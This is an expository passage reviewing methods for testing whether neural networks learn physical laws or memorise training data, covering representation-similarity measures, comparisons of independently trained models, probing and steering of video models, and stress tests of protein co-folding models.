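A 1-metre pendulum has a period of 2.01 seconds. If the planted value is 2.41 and the network predicts 2.31, s is 0.75. It would be 0 if the network followed the law exactly and 1 if it recalled the planted value. An intervention can then test where the network stores each kind of content. If removing some directions from a layer lowers s but leaves predictions for new pendulums intact, those directions carry memorised values. They carry something general if removing them makes the new predictions worse without changing s. This test would be a counterpart to the restricted and excluded losses. Like any other intervention,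 it could mislead if the network has spare copies of the content or if the removal produces unnatural activations.

Some features of the image and arithmetic experiments don't carry over to continuous data. Random labels leave the most common label for each kind of picture unchanged, but random periods shift the average period at a given pendulum length. If a fifth of the pendulums are given periods picked at random from the others, a smooth curve fitted by least squares predicts 1.53 seconds for a half-metre pendulum instead of 1.42. Adding random offsets that average zero to the true periods avoids this shift.

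Closely spaced inputs cause a harder problem. The Rules-and-Facts model can store a fact without disturbing the rule because its inputs barely overlap. But ten thousand pendulum lengths spread between 0.5 and 1.5 metres are a tenth of a millimetre apart. To reproduce an offset of half a second at one length and the true period at the next, a network's output would have to change at 5,000 seconds per metre, while the true period changes at about 1 second per metre. Most networks would probably fit a smooth curve that misses such a fact. A low s would then show that the network couldn't store that kind of fact, not that it works from the law. Inputs with thousands of independent values, such as detailed snapshots of turbulent fluids, should behave more like those in the image experiments.

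Planted facts also imitate only one kind of sample-specific content, memorised single examples. The red balls and blue squares in Kang and colleagues' videos were a regularity shared by the whole dataset, which a network can learn without storing any individual clip. Also, s is undefined for an ordinary pendulum with no offset, because recalling the training example and applying the law give the same answer. Finding out whether the network memorised that pendulum requires comparing it with another network that was not trained on that pendulum.

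## Comparing networks trained on different samples

Suppose an engineer trains two networks of the same design on different pendulums from the same simulator. Whatever reflects the physics should appear in both networks, while details learned from particular pendulums should differ between them. The comparison doesn't require a candidate law, so researchers can use it when they don't know what to probe for.

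Agreement between networks doesn't prove that they are right, though. Let T̂ be the predicted period of a pendulum and T the true one. Averaged over many possible training samples, the squared error has two parts:

average of (T̂ − T)² = (average T̂ − T)² + variance of T̂

Comparing networks trained on different samples measures only the variance, which is how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. It does not measure the other term of the error, the squared bias, which the networks have in common.

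Network B, which returns the period of the closest stored pendulum, shows that networks trained on different samples can agree and still be wrong. Two copies that each store ten random lengths would typically differ by several hundredths of a second, while two that each store a thousand would typically differ by less than a thousandth of a second. For a 4-metre pendulum, both copies with a thousand lengths would return about 2.46 seconds, which is wrong by 1.55 seconds. Agreement shows that the networks no longer depend on which examples they received, but they may still share a lookup table, reproduce the same quirk of the simulator or extrapolate badly in the same way.

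### A score for comparing layers

Researchers can compare two networks' outputs directly, but the fifth unit of one network has no special relation to the fifth unit of another. Kornblith and colleagues proposed a popular solution, centred kernel alignment (CKA), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Both networks process the same inputs. X is a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and Y is the same for the other network. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version is

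CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change it.

CKA mostly reflects whatever varies most. Suppose each network has a layer of two units. In both networks, one unit encodes the pendulum's length, with a standard deviation of 1. The other encodes some detail that only that network has picked up, with a standard deviation of s. If length and the two details are unrelated, then

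CKA = 1 / (1 + s⁴)

The score is 0.99 when s is 1/3 and 0.01 when s is 3, although both layers encode length perfectly in each case. Two layers could also score 0.99 because both respond strongly to brightness, even if only one of them encodes length.

The CKA score also depends on the number of inputs. Two layers of 1,000 units with independent random activations have a CKA of about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs and about 0.02 on 50,000. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists an unbiased version among the variants of CKA.

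A high score doesn't guarantee that two layers do the same job, either. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in which CKA indicated high similarity between a layer and an edited copy, even though the edit had cut accuracy by more than 15 percent. It also reports that researchers set the CKA scores between layers to values of their choice while barely changing how the networks functioned. CKA is therefore most useful for ranking comparisons made on the same inputs, and a single value such as 0.8 is not very informative on its own.

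### Networks that memorise the same labels

Networks that generalise do tend to resemble one another more than networks that memorise. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained groups of five networks on small photographs with either the true labels or random ones. They used a different measure from CKA. It finds the weighted sum of units in one layer that correlates most strongly with a weighted sum in the other, then the next such pair, and so on. The distance between the layers is

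d = 1 − (α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …)

where each ρ is a pair's correlation and each α is larger for pairs that account for more of the layer's activity.

In the early layers, the generalising networks were as similar to one another as the memorising networks were, probably because any network needs to detect edges and textures. In the later layers, the generalising networks were clearly more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks were no more similar to one another than to the generalising ones, even though all the memorising networks had learned the same random labels.

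All the networks in a group trained on the same images and labels and differed only in their random starting weights, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of changing the sample. Because networks trained on the same sample can still differ a good deal, a comparison across samples needs a baseline from networks trained on one sample with different starting weights. Morcos and colleagues also found that the distance between two networks had a correlation of −0.96 with their accuracy on new images. But the networks varied in width, and wider ones were both more accurate and more alike, so width may explain the correlation.

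Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, looked at what memorising networks do with images they have never seen. They trained 20 networks from different random starts on the same random labels and measured how much the networks' predicted probabilities differed:

disagreement = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the uncertainty of a prediction, so disagreement is zero if all the networks give the same probabilities and largest if each is certain of a different class. By the end of training, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, they became more confident and disagreed more. For any given new image, the labels predicted by networks with different starts were spread evenly over the classes. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed little on either set.

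Copies of network B built from the same examples would always agree, because they measure closeness in the same way. Attri and Guth's networks therefore didn't select the closest training image using any shared measure of closeness. Attri and Guth got the same result with images of random pixels, so the result doesn't depend on the structure of natural photographs.

Disagreement on new inputs is therefore a good warning sign for memorisation of arbitrary facts. It would be less useful for detecting a network that memorised the true periods of many pendulums, because any sensible way of interpolating between those periods gives nearly the same answer.

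### Diffusion models trained on separate sets of faces

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of diffusion models on sets of face photographs with no image in common. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, then generates new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The researchers gave both models in each pair the same starting noise and compared the results.

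Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two models on different sets of photographs. With up to 100 photographs each, the models reproduced pictures from their own training sets. With 1,000, they produced distorted versions of training pictures. With 100,000, they generated nearly identical faces that no longer resembled any picture in either set. The researchers had removed duplicates, so copies shared between the sets can't explain the similarity. Each model's errors on training images also matched its errors on new images at every noise level.

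Agreement between networks trained on different samples is much stronger evidence against copying than good accuracy on held-out data. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as near-zero variance between models, and note that this does not rule out bias. Both of their training sets came from one collection, so both models would learn any quirk in how its makers chose or cropped the photographs. The models also had the same architecture.

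Another of their experiments shows that such networks have a bias of their own. They trained networks on simple artificial images for which the best way to remove slight noise is known. The networks came close to this method but kept wave-like patterns that it would have removed. Networks that share this tendency would probably agree on the unwanted patterns too.

### Agreement without the main factor

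Even when the networks have no such bias, they can agree closely and still miss the most important structure in the data. Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, prove this for a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each training example is a list of d random numbers with the covariance

Σ = I + β · u uᵀ

The data vary equally in every direction except u, where the variance is larger by β. The direction u represents the main latent factor, a hidden cause that affects many of the recorded numbers at once, as lighting does in a photograph. The generator estimates the covariance from n examples, adds σ² to the variance in every direction, and uses the square root of the resulting matrix to turn random noise into new examples.

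Maillard and Goldt follow three overlaps, each between 0 and 1. The memorisation overlap compares a generated example with the most similar training example. When d is very large and σ is zero, it falls roughly as √(2 log n / n), to about 0.3 at 100 examples. The convergence overlap, q, compares what two generators with separate training sets produce from the same noise. The recovery overlap, Q, compares the directions in which the two generators' outputs vary most. With γ = n/d examples per dimension and σ at zero,

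q = (average of √λ)²

Q = (β²γ − 1) / (β(1 + βγ)) if γ is above 1/β², and 0 otherwise

where the λ are the variances that the generator estimates along its main axes. As the training set grows, these variances approach their true value of 1 and q approaches 1. The formulas give:

| Examples per dimension | q | Q, weak factor (β = 0.5) | Q, strong factor (β = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.38 |
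| 1 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

At four examples per dimension, two generators trained on different samples produce nearly the same outputs, but neither has learned the weak factor at all. They learn the strong factor before their outputs converge.

Networks can achieve convergence without recovery because q averages over every direction. If each example has 1,000 numbers, u is one direction in 1,000, and getting it wrong barely affects the overlap between whole outputs. Maillard and Goldt relate each overlap to a standard distance between the true distribution and the learned one. Convergence controls the KL divergence per dimension, which covers the distribution as a whole. Recovery controls the maximum-sliced distance, which is the largest mismatch along any single direction.

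In real photographs, a few broad patterns of light and dark account for most of the variance, so two models agree on the leading direction after very few examples. To remove this effect, Maillard and Goldt split each image into waves of different frequencies, put all the frequencies on the same scale and looked for the strongest pattern of correlation among them. The overlap computed after this correction stayed near zero when they scrambled the waves' positions, which destroys those correlations but keeps the balance of frequencies. The scrambling didn't change q or the ordinary Q. On images from trained diffusion models, including those of Kadkhodaie and colleagues, the corrected overlap rose sharply at a certain training set size.

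The exact theory covers only linear generators and normally distributed data. The recovery overlap also only compares two models with each other. In the theory, two generators have only the data in common, so they can match on u only if both have recovered it. Real networks may also share an architecture, which could lead both to the same wrong factor. A latent factor is a direction of strong shared variation, which need not correspond to a physical law.

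The result matters for physics because a law may involve only a small part of what a dataset records. Maillard and Goldt warn that a model could generate convincing samples and still mislead scientists who use it to understand the system.

### Models of molecules, materials and proteins

The broadest comparison on physical data includes networks that differ in almost everything. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared the last hidden layers of 59 models. Many were interatomic potentials, which take the positions of atoms and predict energies and forces. Others read molecules as strings of text, or proteins as sequences or three-dimensional structures, and a few were general language models. The comparisons used 50,000 structures from each of several collections and four measures:

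- CKNNA, their main measure, is CKA restricted to pairs of structures that are close neighbours in both layers. They counted the 25 nearest neighbours of each structure.
- Distance correlation compares all the distances between structures in one layer with the same distances in the other.
- Intrinsic dimension estimates how many numbers it takes to describe where a structure lies in a layer.
- Information imbalance takes each structure's nearest neighbour in layer f and finds how that neighbour ranks by closeness in layer g:

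  Δ(f → g) ≈ (2/N) · average rank

  where N is the number of structures. It is near 0 if f's neighbours are also neighbours in g, and near 1 if the layers are unrelated.

The alignment between models that read text strings and models that read atomic positions was stronger than the alignment between language and vision models in earlier work. For proteins, the alignment between sequence models and structure models was nearly twice as strong as the strongest such alignment for small molecules. Intrinsic dimension was about 5 for small molecules and about 10 for the most varied materials, and it differed little between most architectures. The better interatomic potentials were at predicting the energies of materials, the more similar they were to the best one, UMA Medium. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models are converging on a common representation of physical reality.

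### Shared data or shared architecture

Shared training data could explain much of this agreement. The training data for UMA Medium and several of the other models included OMat24, the collection of materials that supplied the test structures for the energy result. The other models trained on it would probably predict its energies well and resemble UMA Medium even if they had learned nothing beyond that collection.

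Edamadaka and colleagues found that, on familiar materials, models that shared a training set resembled one another more than models that shared an architecture. For example, an eSEN model trained on OMat24 was closer to an EquiformerV2 model trained on the same data than to an eSEN model trained on a different collection. If the layers held mainly physics, the simple logic of changing the sample would predict the opposite.

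MACE-OFF, an interatomic potential trained on small molecules, predicted their energies well but was unlike the other strong models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of convergence. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and note that Orb V3, the model the others resembled, does better on a more varied test. But Orb V3 and most of the others were trained on materials, so MACE-OFF may look like the exception only because it learned from different data.

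Most of the materials models had never trained on anything like the large and complex molecules in OMol25, and almost all of them predicted these molecules' energies poorly. Yet by information imbalance, their layers were more alike on these molecules than on familiar materials, and they clustered by architecture instead of training set. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models collapse onto representations that leave out important chemistry. CKNNA was lower for these molecules than for familiar materials, so the layers matched in broad arrangement but less in close neighbours. The two copies of network B at 4 metres were also alike despite failing.

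Some of the evidence withstands both objections. Among EquiformerV2 models trained on the same data, the larger ones were closer to UMA, so shared data is not the only influence. Molformer and the Orb models aligned even though they share neither training data nor architecture. Molformer learned from text strings describing molecules, while the Orb models learned from the positions of atoms in materials.

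However, the models may agree only on something quite basic. The small molecules in this test were close to their most stable shapes, so a text string that specifies which atoms are bonded nearly determines the atoms' positions too. Two models could also agree because both group molecules with the same numbers of carbon, oxygen and nitrogen atoms. Comparing the models with a plain list of atom counts would show how much alignment this grouping produces without any learning, but the test of 59 models did not include such a list.

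A shared approximation can also make materials models agree, even when their training sets are entirely separate. The energies they train on come from density functional theory, an approximate method for solving the equations of quantum mechanics, and nearly all of the models rely on one version of it, PBE, or a close relative. If PBE gets some bond slightly wrong, every model that learns from it can make the same error. The alignment between these models is therefore good evidence that they encode more than individual examples, but much weaker evidence that they encode laws that hold beyond their data.

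### Small changes to the data

Instead of replacing the whole sample, a researcher can ask how a network would respond to a slight change in the data. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, adapt a quantity from the physics of magnets, where the susceptibility is the change in magnetisation per unit change in an outside field. Here the data distribution takes the place of the field. They choose a physical quantity ψ(x) for each state x and give states with a high ψ slightly more weight:

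q_h(x) ∝ q(x) · e^(hψ(x))

At h = 0, this is the original distribution q. The susceptibility is

χ = (1/c) · d/dh [average of φ(w)]

where φ(w) is a measure of the network with weights w, such as its loss (prediction error), and c is a constant. The average runs over many weight settings near those of the trained network, with settings that fit the data well counting for more. The constant c determines how strongly a good fit counts.

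Measuring χ doesn't require retraining. When h increases from zero, a network's average loss changes at a rate equal to the covariance, across states, between ψ and the loss ℓ on each state. Writing C(w) for that covariance, Hitchcock and colleagues obtain

χ ≈ −Cov(φ(w), C(w))

with the outer covariance taken across the nearby weight settings. C(w) is high if a setting makes its largest errors on states with a high ψ.

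They applied this to a transformer that predicts how identical discs move in a box under gravity. Colliding discs push each other apart with a force proportional to their overlap, and ψ was the total collision force in a state. Only the attention heads can pass information between discs in this network, so they varied only the heads' weights. Early in training, χ was positive, meaning that nearby weight settings with a lower overall loss did comparatively worse on states with strong collisions. Later, χ turned negative just as the error on colliding discs fell rapidly. When they varied all the weights, χ stayed flat.

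Hitchcock and colleagues interpret the change of sign as the point at which the network becomes well suited to states with many collisions. The formula supports only the narrower claim that more weight on collisions would now help the heads reduce their overall loss. The fall in collision error, measured separately, shows that the network had learned to handle collisions. Repeating the measurement with an unrelated quantity, such as the discs' average horizontal position, would show whether the change of sign is specific to collisions.

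In a second experiment, a transformer learned to generate grids of 16 by 16 sites in which a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. The susceptibility at sites that had to be occupied to complete the path suggested that the network would learn to complete paths better from sparser grids. To test this, the researchers retrained it with more of the sparse grids or more of the dense ones. It learned to produce complete paths faster with more sparse grids and more slowly with more dense ones. Simpler measures, such as the loss itself, didn't predict this as clearly. Both systems are small simulations, and Hitchcock and colleagues did not systematically check how much the results depend on the settings of their sampling method.

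These experiments show how training on certain states affects what a network learns, but they don't show whether it has learned a collision law or a good approximation that works only for the training conditions. The same mathematics can be used to measure memorisation more directly. Other researchers let h control the weight of one training example and let φ be the loss on another. If φ were the loss on the same example, the susceptibility would estimate how much the network's prediction for a pendulum depends on having trained on that pendulum, without the need to train a second network.

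## Physics in the layers of video models

A video network receives pixels, whereas many of the networks described so far received physical quantities, such as a pendulum's angle or a planet's coordinates. A clip of 16 colour frames, each 224 pixels square, contains about 2.4 million numbers, none of which is a position, a speed or a mass. If the network computes those quantities, it has to do so from patterns of colour that also depend on the lighting, the background and the camera. For example, a ball rolling at 2 metres per second crosses twice as many pixels per frame if the camera is half as far away.

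Both the network and a probe can also easily use appearance as a shortcut, because clips of one experiment usually share a room and a camera angle. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the frames, which preserves each frame's appearance but destroys the motion. They can also use matched clips that look alike until one breaks a physical law.

### The physics emergence zone

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) studies two families of frozen video encoders. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of a clip, and VideoMAE-v2 learns by reconstructing the hidden pixels. Both are transformers that divide a clip into patches, each covering a small square of the image over two successive frames.

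The first test used IntPhys, a benchmark of matched possible and impossible simulated clips. In the impossible clips, an object vanishes, changes shape or suddenly reverses its path. For every layer, Joseph and colleagues averaged the activations over all patches and fitted a linear probe to tell the two kinds of clip apart. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near 50% in the early layers, then climbed steeply to about 85–95% around a third of the way through the network. The researchers call this region the physics emergence zone. Accuracy peaked in the middle third and fell towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar rise, but the smaller versions did not show it reliably.

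A test of which quantities become readable in the emergence zone used simulated clips of a single ball under a fixed overhead camera. One set of 392 clips combined eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. In another 280 clips, the ball started at rest and accelerated at 2 to 10 m/s². Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but could read direction reliably only from the emergence zone onwards.

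Speed may be readable so early because it takes little computation. A faster ball changes the pixels more between frames, whichever way it rolls. Each patch spans two frames, so even the first layer can measure this change. The early layers also held some information about direction, but it was tied to particular places in the image. A direction probe fitted on one half of the frame worked well on the other half only from the emergence zone onwards. This is good evidence that the later layers encode direction itself rather than a local visual pattern.

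Joseph and colleagues also tried tasks that don't depend on coherent motion. Probes for counting objects and classifying photographs showed no such rise at a third of the depth, but a probe for detecting shuffled frames did. The emergence zone therefore seems to concern how frames fit together over time, which physics requires but is not specific to it. They report no probes on untrained encoders or raw pixels. Such probes would be especially useful for judging the early readings of speed. The ball clips all share one floor, one light and one camera, so the background can't serve as a cue, but the results don't show whether the same probe would work in another scene.

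### Blocking attention

Joseph and colleagues then stopped patches in the emergence zone of V-JEPA 2 Large from attending to nearby patches:

| Attention blocked | Direction, R² | IntPhys accuracy | Photograph accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Up to 7 patches away | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Up to 3 time steps away | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Up to 3 patches and 1 time step away | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

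The paper concludes that direction and plausibility depend on a shared mechanism, local attention, but the results fit this only loosely. Blocking attention within three time steps reduced plausibility almost to chance while direction stayed fairly readable, and the combined block nearly destroyed direction but left some of the plausibility signal. The three-step block is also hardly local, because a clip has only eight time steps and the block removes 44 of the 64 possible pairings. All of the blocks removed nearby attention, so the results don't show whether distance matters. Blocking an equal share of long-range attention would test this.

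### Does the encoder work like a physics engine?

A physics engine, the program that moves objects in a video game, keeps a short list of variables for each object and reuses them in every calculation. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the encoders don't work this way, based on five comparisons:

| A physics engine would | In the encoders |
|---|---|
| Derive acceleration from velocity | Acceleration is readable as early as velocity |
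| Store horizontal and vertical velocity | Speed and direction are the more natural division |
| Reuse motion variables in other judgements | Direction and plausibility occupy almost unrelated parts of a layer |
| Store each variable compactly | Direction takes up dozens of dimensions |
| Keep each object's variables in one place | Direction is readable from patches across the frame |

The finding about acceleration has a simpler explanation. Every accelerating ball started at rest, so over a clip of length T, a ball with acceleration a has an average speed of

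aT/2

A probe that reads average speed can therefore read acceleration by rescaling that speed. Telling the two apart would require balls that start at different speeds.

Only 7–13% of the space used by the plausibility probes lay within the space used by the direction probes, about what two random spaces of those sizes would share. But a physics engine could give the same result. A clip is impossible when events differ from what the engine predicts, and this is no more likely for a ball rolling left than for one rolling right, so plausibility would be unrelated to direction even if the engine had used direction to compute it.

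The evidence that direction is spread across many features is stronger. Joseph and colleagues used repeated probing, much as in iterative nullspace projection, and had to remove roughly 40–50 features in the emergence zone before new probes failed. They then edited the activations to make a ball appear to roll in a chosen direction, and checked the result with a separate probe fitted to different clips. The average error stayed above 50° when they edited along one to five of the original probes, but fell to 11.9° with 20. They edited and read the activations in the same layer, so this doesn't show that later layers use direction.

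These results count against a simple design in which a layer stores each variable along a single direction. A network could still hold many copies of an object's velocity and use them as a physics engine would. Clips of a single ball can't show whether the encoder keeps the velocities of different objects separate. On a benchmark with several moving objects, direction of motion became more readable at the same depth, but this doesn't show how the encoder organises the objects' variables.

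### A comparison of pretraining methods

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compares V-JEPA and VideoMAE encoders with LTX-Video, a video generator, on two strictly scored benchmarks. In Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), a probe must label both of two similar clips correctly, so random guessing scores 25%. In IntPhys2, the probe must rate both physically possible clips of a scene above both impossible ones, which random scoring achieves one time in six.

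With a small neural network as the probe, V-JEPA 2 scored 51.6% on MVP at a quarter of its depth and 86.3% at its last layer. On IntPhys2, it scored about 16%, no better than guessing, at a quarter of its depth and 54.2% at three quarters.

Punzo and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2's last layer gave the best MVP score with all three kinds of probe, whereas Joseph and colleagues found that the plausibility signal weakens towards the output. The two studies used different clips and partly different probes, which may explain the disagreement. Punzo and colleagues probed only four depths (25%, 50%, 75% and 100%), so their results cannot show whether there is a sharp rise at one third of the depth.

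No pretraining method was best on both benchmarks. With a probe that can compare patches across time, the original V-JEPA led on MVP with 95.0%, and the original VideoMAE led on IntPhys2 with 73.9%. LTX-Video came last on both, with 83.0% and 48.4%. The IntPhys2 test set had only 51 scenes, and V-JEPA 2's score there had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three runs. The models also learned from different data, so the gaps between them can't be attributed to the pretraining method.

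Punzo and colleagues tested for appearance cues. When they repeated a single frame for the whole clip, V-JEPA 2's best MVP score fell from 94.0% to 21.5%, so a still image was not enough. Shuffling the frames reduced it only to 64.4%. On IntPhys2, shuffling didn't change the newer V-JEPA 2.1's score with two of the three probes. Some of the signal therefore doesn't depend on the order of the frames. For example, an object that appears in only some frames could be a clue in any order.

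The probes were not refitted to the altered clips, so part of each drop may reflect unfamiliar input. With random labels, the time-comparing probe fell to about chance, which is evidence against pure memorisation. However, untrained encoders were not probed, and the fitting and test sets both deliberately included every source of MVP clips, so the probes were never tested on an entirely new kind of scene.

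### Steering VideoMAE

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) pushed the activations of a 12-layer VideoMAE along the direction of a plausibility probe. A strong enough push made the probe classify every IntPhys test clip as impossible, and the opposite push made it classify every clip as possible. Alam concludes that the effect is localised to the physics emergence zone and the layers before it.

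The probe accuracies don't support a distinct zone. Layer 5 had the highest accuracy, at 70.1% with a stated error of 1.3 points, but the first layer, layer 0, reached 69.8% with an error of 3.5 points. Alam defines the zone as all layers within 5 points of the best, which would include layers 2, 3 and 11, but the paper marks them as outside it. A probe that does as well on the first layer as on the best one may be detecting something simple, such as how much the picture changes.

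The steering results can't locate the effect either. Alam read every classification from layer 5. Pushes at layers 0 to 5 changed the classifications and pushes at layers 6 to 11 didn't, but the network computes its layers in order, so a push at layer 6 or later can't affect layer 5, whatever the layers encode. A strong enough push at layer 5 will also produce either answer, because moving activations along a probe's direction always changes the probe's reading. A valid test would read the result from the last layer or from the pixels that VideoMAE reconstructs.

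Alam used equal numbers of possible and impossible clips, but reports no steering along random directions and no probes on an untrained network. Alam also doesn't say whether matched clips were kept on the same side of the training-validation split. When a probe scored below 50% on the validation clips, Alam reversed its answers and reported the higher score. With 72 clips, a probe that guessed at random would then average about 55%.

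### Do generators know more than they show?

Researchers can also compare a video generator's output with its layers. Realistic output can still break physical laws. Kang and colleagues' generators broke these laws outside their training range. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests well-known generators such as Sora and Runway for this problem.

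Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, looked for physics inside three diffusion models that generate video. These models work on a latent, a compressed version of the video that a separate network produces. To obtain activations for existing clips, the researchers ran the process backwards, from the clean latent towards noise:

Z_k = Z_{k+1} − Δt · v(Z_{k+1}, t_{k+1})

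Here Z_k is the latent at step k, Δt is the step size in the model's time t, and v is the rate of change that the model computes.

Linear probes on WAN-1.3B, one of the generators, classified 81.3% of clips correctly, averaged over its layers and two benchmarks, compared with 71.4% for V-JEPA 2 Large. Probes on the clean latent scored 50%, no better than chance. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the generators build physical information themselves and encode more of it than their videos show.

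Averaging over layers puts V-JEPA 2 at a disadvantage because its early layers perform close to chance, as Joseph and colleagues found. WAN's best layer was block 22 of 30, much deeper than one third of the way through the network, although Esmati and colleagues call this consistent with the emergence zone. Adding noise to WAN's early blocks harmed the plausibility of its videos most, so the layers that are easiest to read are not the ones that affect the output most. Esmati and colleagues base their claim that the output falls short on other researchers' tests of generated videos. Their main comparisons include the latent as a baseline, but not an untrained generator or shuffled frames.

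Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, shows that the latent baseline is misleading. When a generator runs backwards without added randomness, its activations depend only on the latent and the text prompt, so by the data-processing inequality no layer can contain more information about plausibility than those two inputs. The linear probe failed on the latent because of how the information was encoded. Ghorbani computed the size of the change between successive frames at each place in the latent of Wan 2.1 and fitted a linear probe to those values. This probe picked out the impossible clip in 78% of IntPhys pairs. Choosing between two clips is easier than judging one, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 81.3%. The result suggests that a probe can do well on IntPhys by detecting abrupt changes in the picture, without using any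 physical law.

Ghorbani also tested the idea of hidden knowledge in models that turn a sentence into the movements of a human figure. At every step, these models provide an estimate of the finished movement, from which the figure's balance can be calculated exactly. The test measures what a layer adds to that estimate:

gain = R²(estimate and layer) − R²(estimate)

A fifth of the way through generation, a linear probe on one model's layer predicted the figure's final balance with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for calculating balance directly from the model's current estimate of the movement. This gap is not evidence that the layer holds knowledge missing from the estimate, because a more flexible readout of the estimate reached 0.89, and adding the layer didn't improve it. The one clear exception was how fast jumping figures fall, where the layers of this type of model added about 0.08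 early on, though the gain faded as generation continued. Ghorbani tested the readouts on new prompts and also compared movements generated from the same prompt, so the readouts can't have succeeded merely by recognising the prompt.

### Predicting pictures without positions

A network may be able to predict moving objects accurately without representing their positions in an editable form. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) studies this in small transformers rather than large video models. In its simulated world, Rayworld, two discs move across a flat scene at constant velocity. The network receives only a strip of 128 pixels, one for each ray from a fixed viewpoint, and learns to predict the next strip.

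A linear probe predicted the discs' positions and velocities from the video model with an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.31 from the raw strips. A probe made from a small neural network did almost as well on an untrained copy of the model as on the trained one, so much of what a flexible probe can recover here doesn't come from training.

Brodjian and colleagues then moved one disc in the simulator and pushed the network's activations until the linear probe gave the new position. They scored the resulting prediction from −1, a match with the original scene, to +1, a match with the edited one. The score was −0.10, so the prediction was about equally far from both. They also trained a second network to convert the simulator's state into activations. Overwriting one layer of the original network with the second network's output gave a score of +0.59.

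Their explanation is that the transformer shifts its recent strips and gradually refines a picture of the next one, without first computing the discs' positions. The second network succeeds because its output approximates that partly refined picture. If this is right, a probe can read physical variables from a network that predicts motion entirely in terms of appearance.

A network trained with a fixed viewpoint has little need for an internal state that works from other viewpoints. Brodjian and colleagues therefore trained networks on frames from changing viewpoints and withheld the next viewpoint until the network had formed its internal state, so that state had to work for any viewpoint. In a version with larger discs and only 8 rays, the score for edits along the linear probe rose from 0.21 to 0.55. The improvement disappeared when the final stage of the network had access to all the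 earlier frames, which supports their explanation. It was also smaller with 128 rays, so changing viewpoints may help less when each frame is more detailed.

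## Protein and weather models on unfamiliar inputs

Models that predict protein structures or global weather are too large for anyone to trace in full, so most claims about the physics they have learned are based on their behaviour. Researchers have two main ways to make that behaviour informative.

One way to tell whether a network relies on physics or memory is to alter an input so that the two lead to different predictions. Suppose every long pendulum in the network's training films swings in front of striped wallpaper. For a short pendulum in front of the same stripes, the square-root law gives a short period, while a remembered link between stripes and slow swings gives a long one. Another way is to remove a class of cases from the training data, such as all pendulums longer than 1 metre, and test the network on that class. Comparing the results with those of a second network trained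 on everything shows whether the missing cases made the difference.

A network that fails such a test doesn't apply the law to those cases, although its layers may still encode quantities that don't affect its output. If the network succeeds, researchers can rule out the kind of memorization they were testing for, but many mechanisms could still have produced the right answer.

### Binding sites that should no longer bind

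A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a particular shape. Many drugs work by binding to a pocket in that shape. Co-folding models predict the protein's shape together with the position of a smaller molecule that binds to it, called the ligand. The best-known model, AlphaFold3, placed about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of their true position on one benchmark, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

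Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether such predictions follow from the forces between atoms. They used AlphaFold3 and three similar models, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Their main example was ATP, a negatively charged molecule that positively charged residues hold in a pocket of the protein CDK2. They replaced the 11 residues closest to the ATP in three different ways. They also ran physics-based simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound:

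| Replacement residues | Time bound in simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None (original protein) | 61% | All place ATP in the pocket |
| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | All keep ATP in the pocket |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | Two keep ATP fully in the pocket, and the others still favour it |
| Residues with opposite properties | 0% | ATP stays in the pocket |

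The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, because ATP often stayed bound to the glycine version in the simulation too. The other two alterations provide stronger evidence. In several of the predictions, the ligand's atoms overlapped with the protein's, which is physically impossible.

The models' failure to remove the ligand is understandable, because they are trained on structures in which a ligand is bound and they have to place it somewhere. The simulations explored only the region around the pocket, so they don't show where else on the protein the ATP might have gone. Having to place the ligand could explain a poor choice of pocket, but it doesn't explain overlapping atoms.

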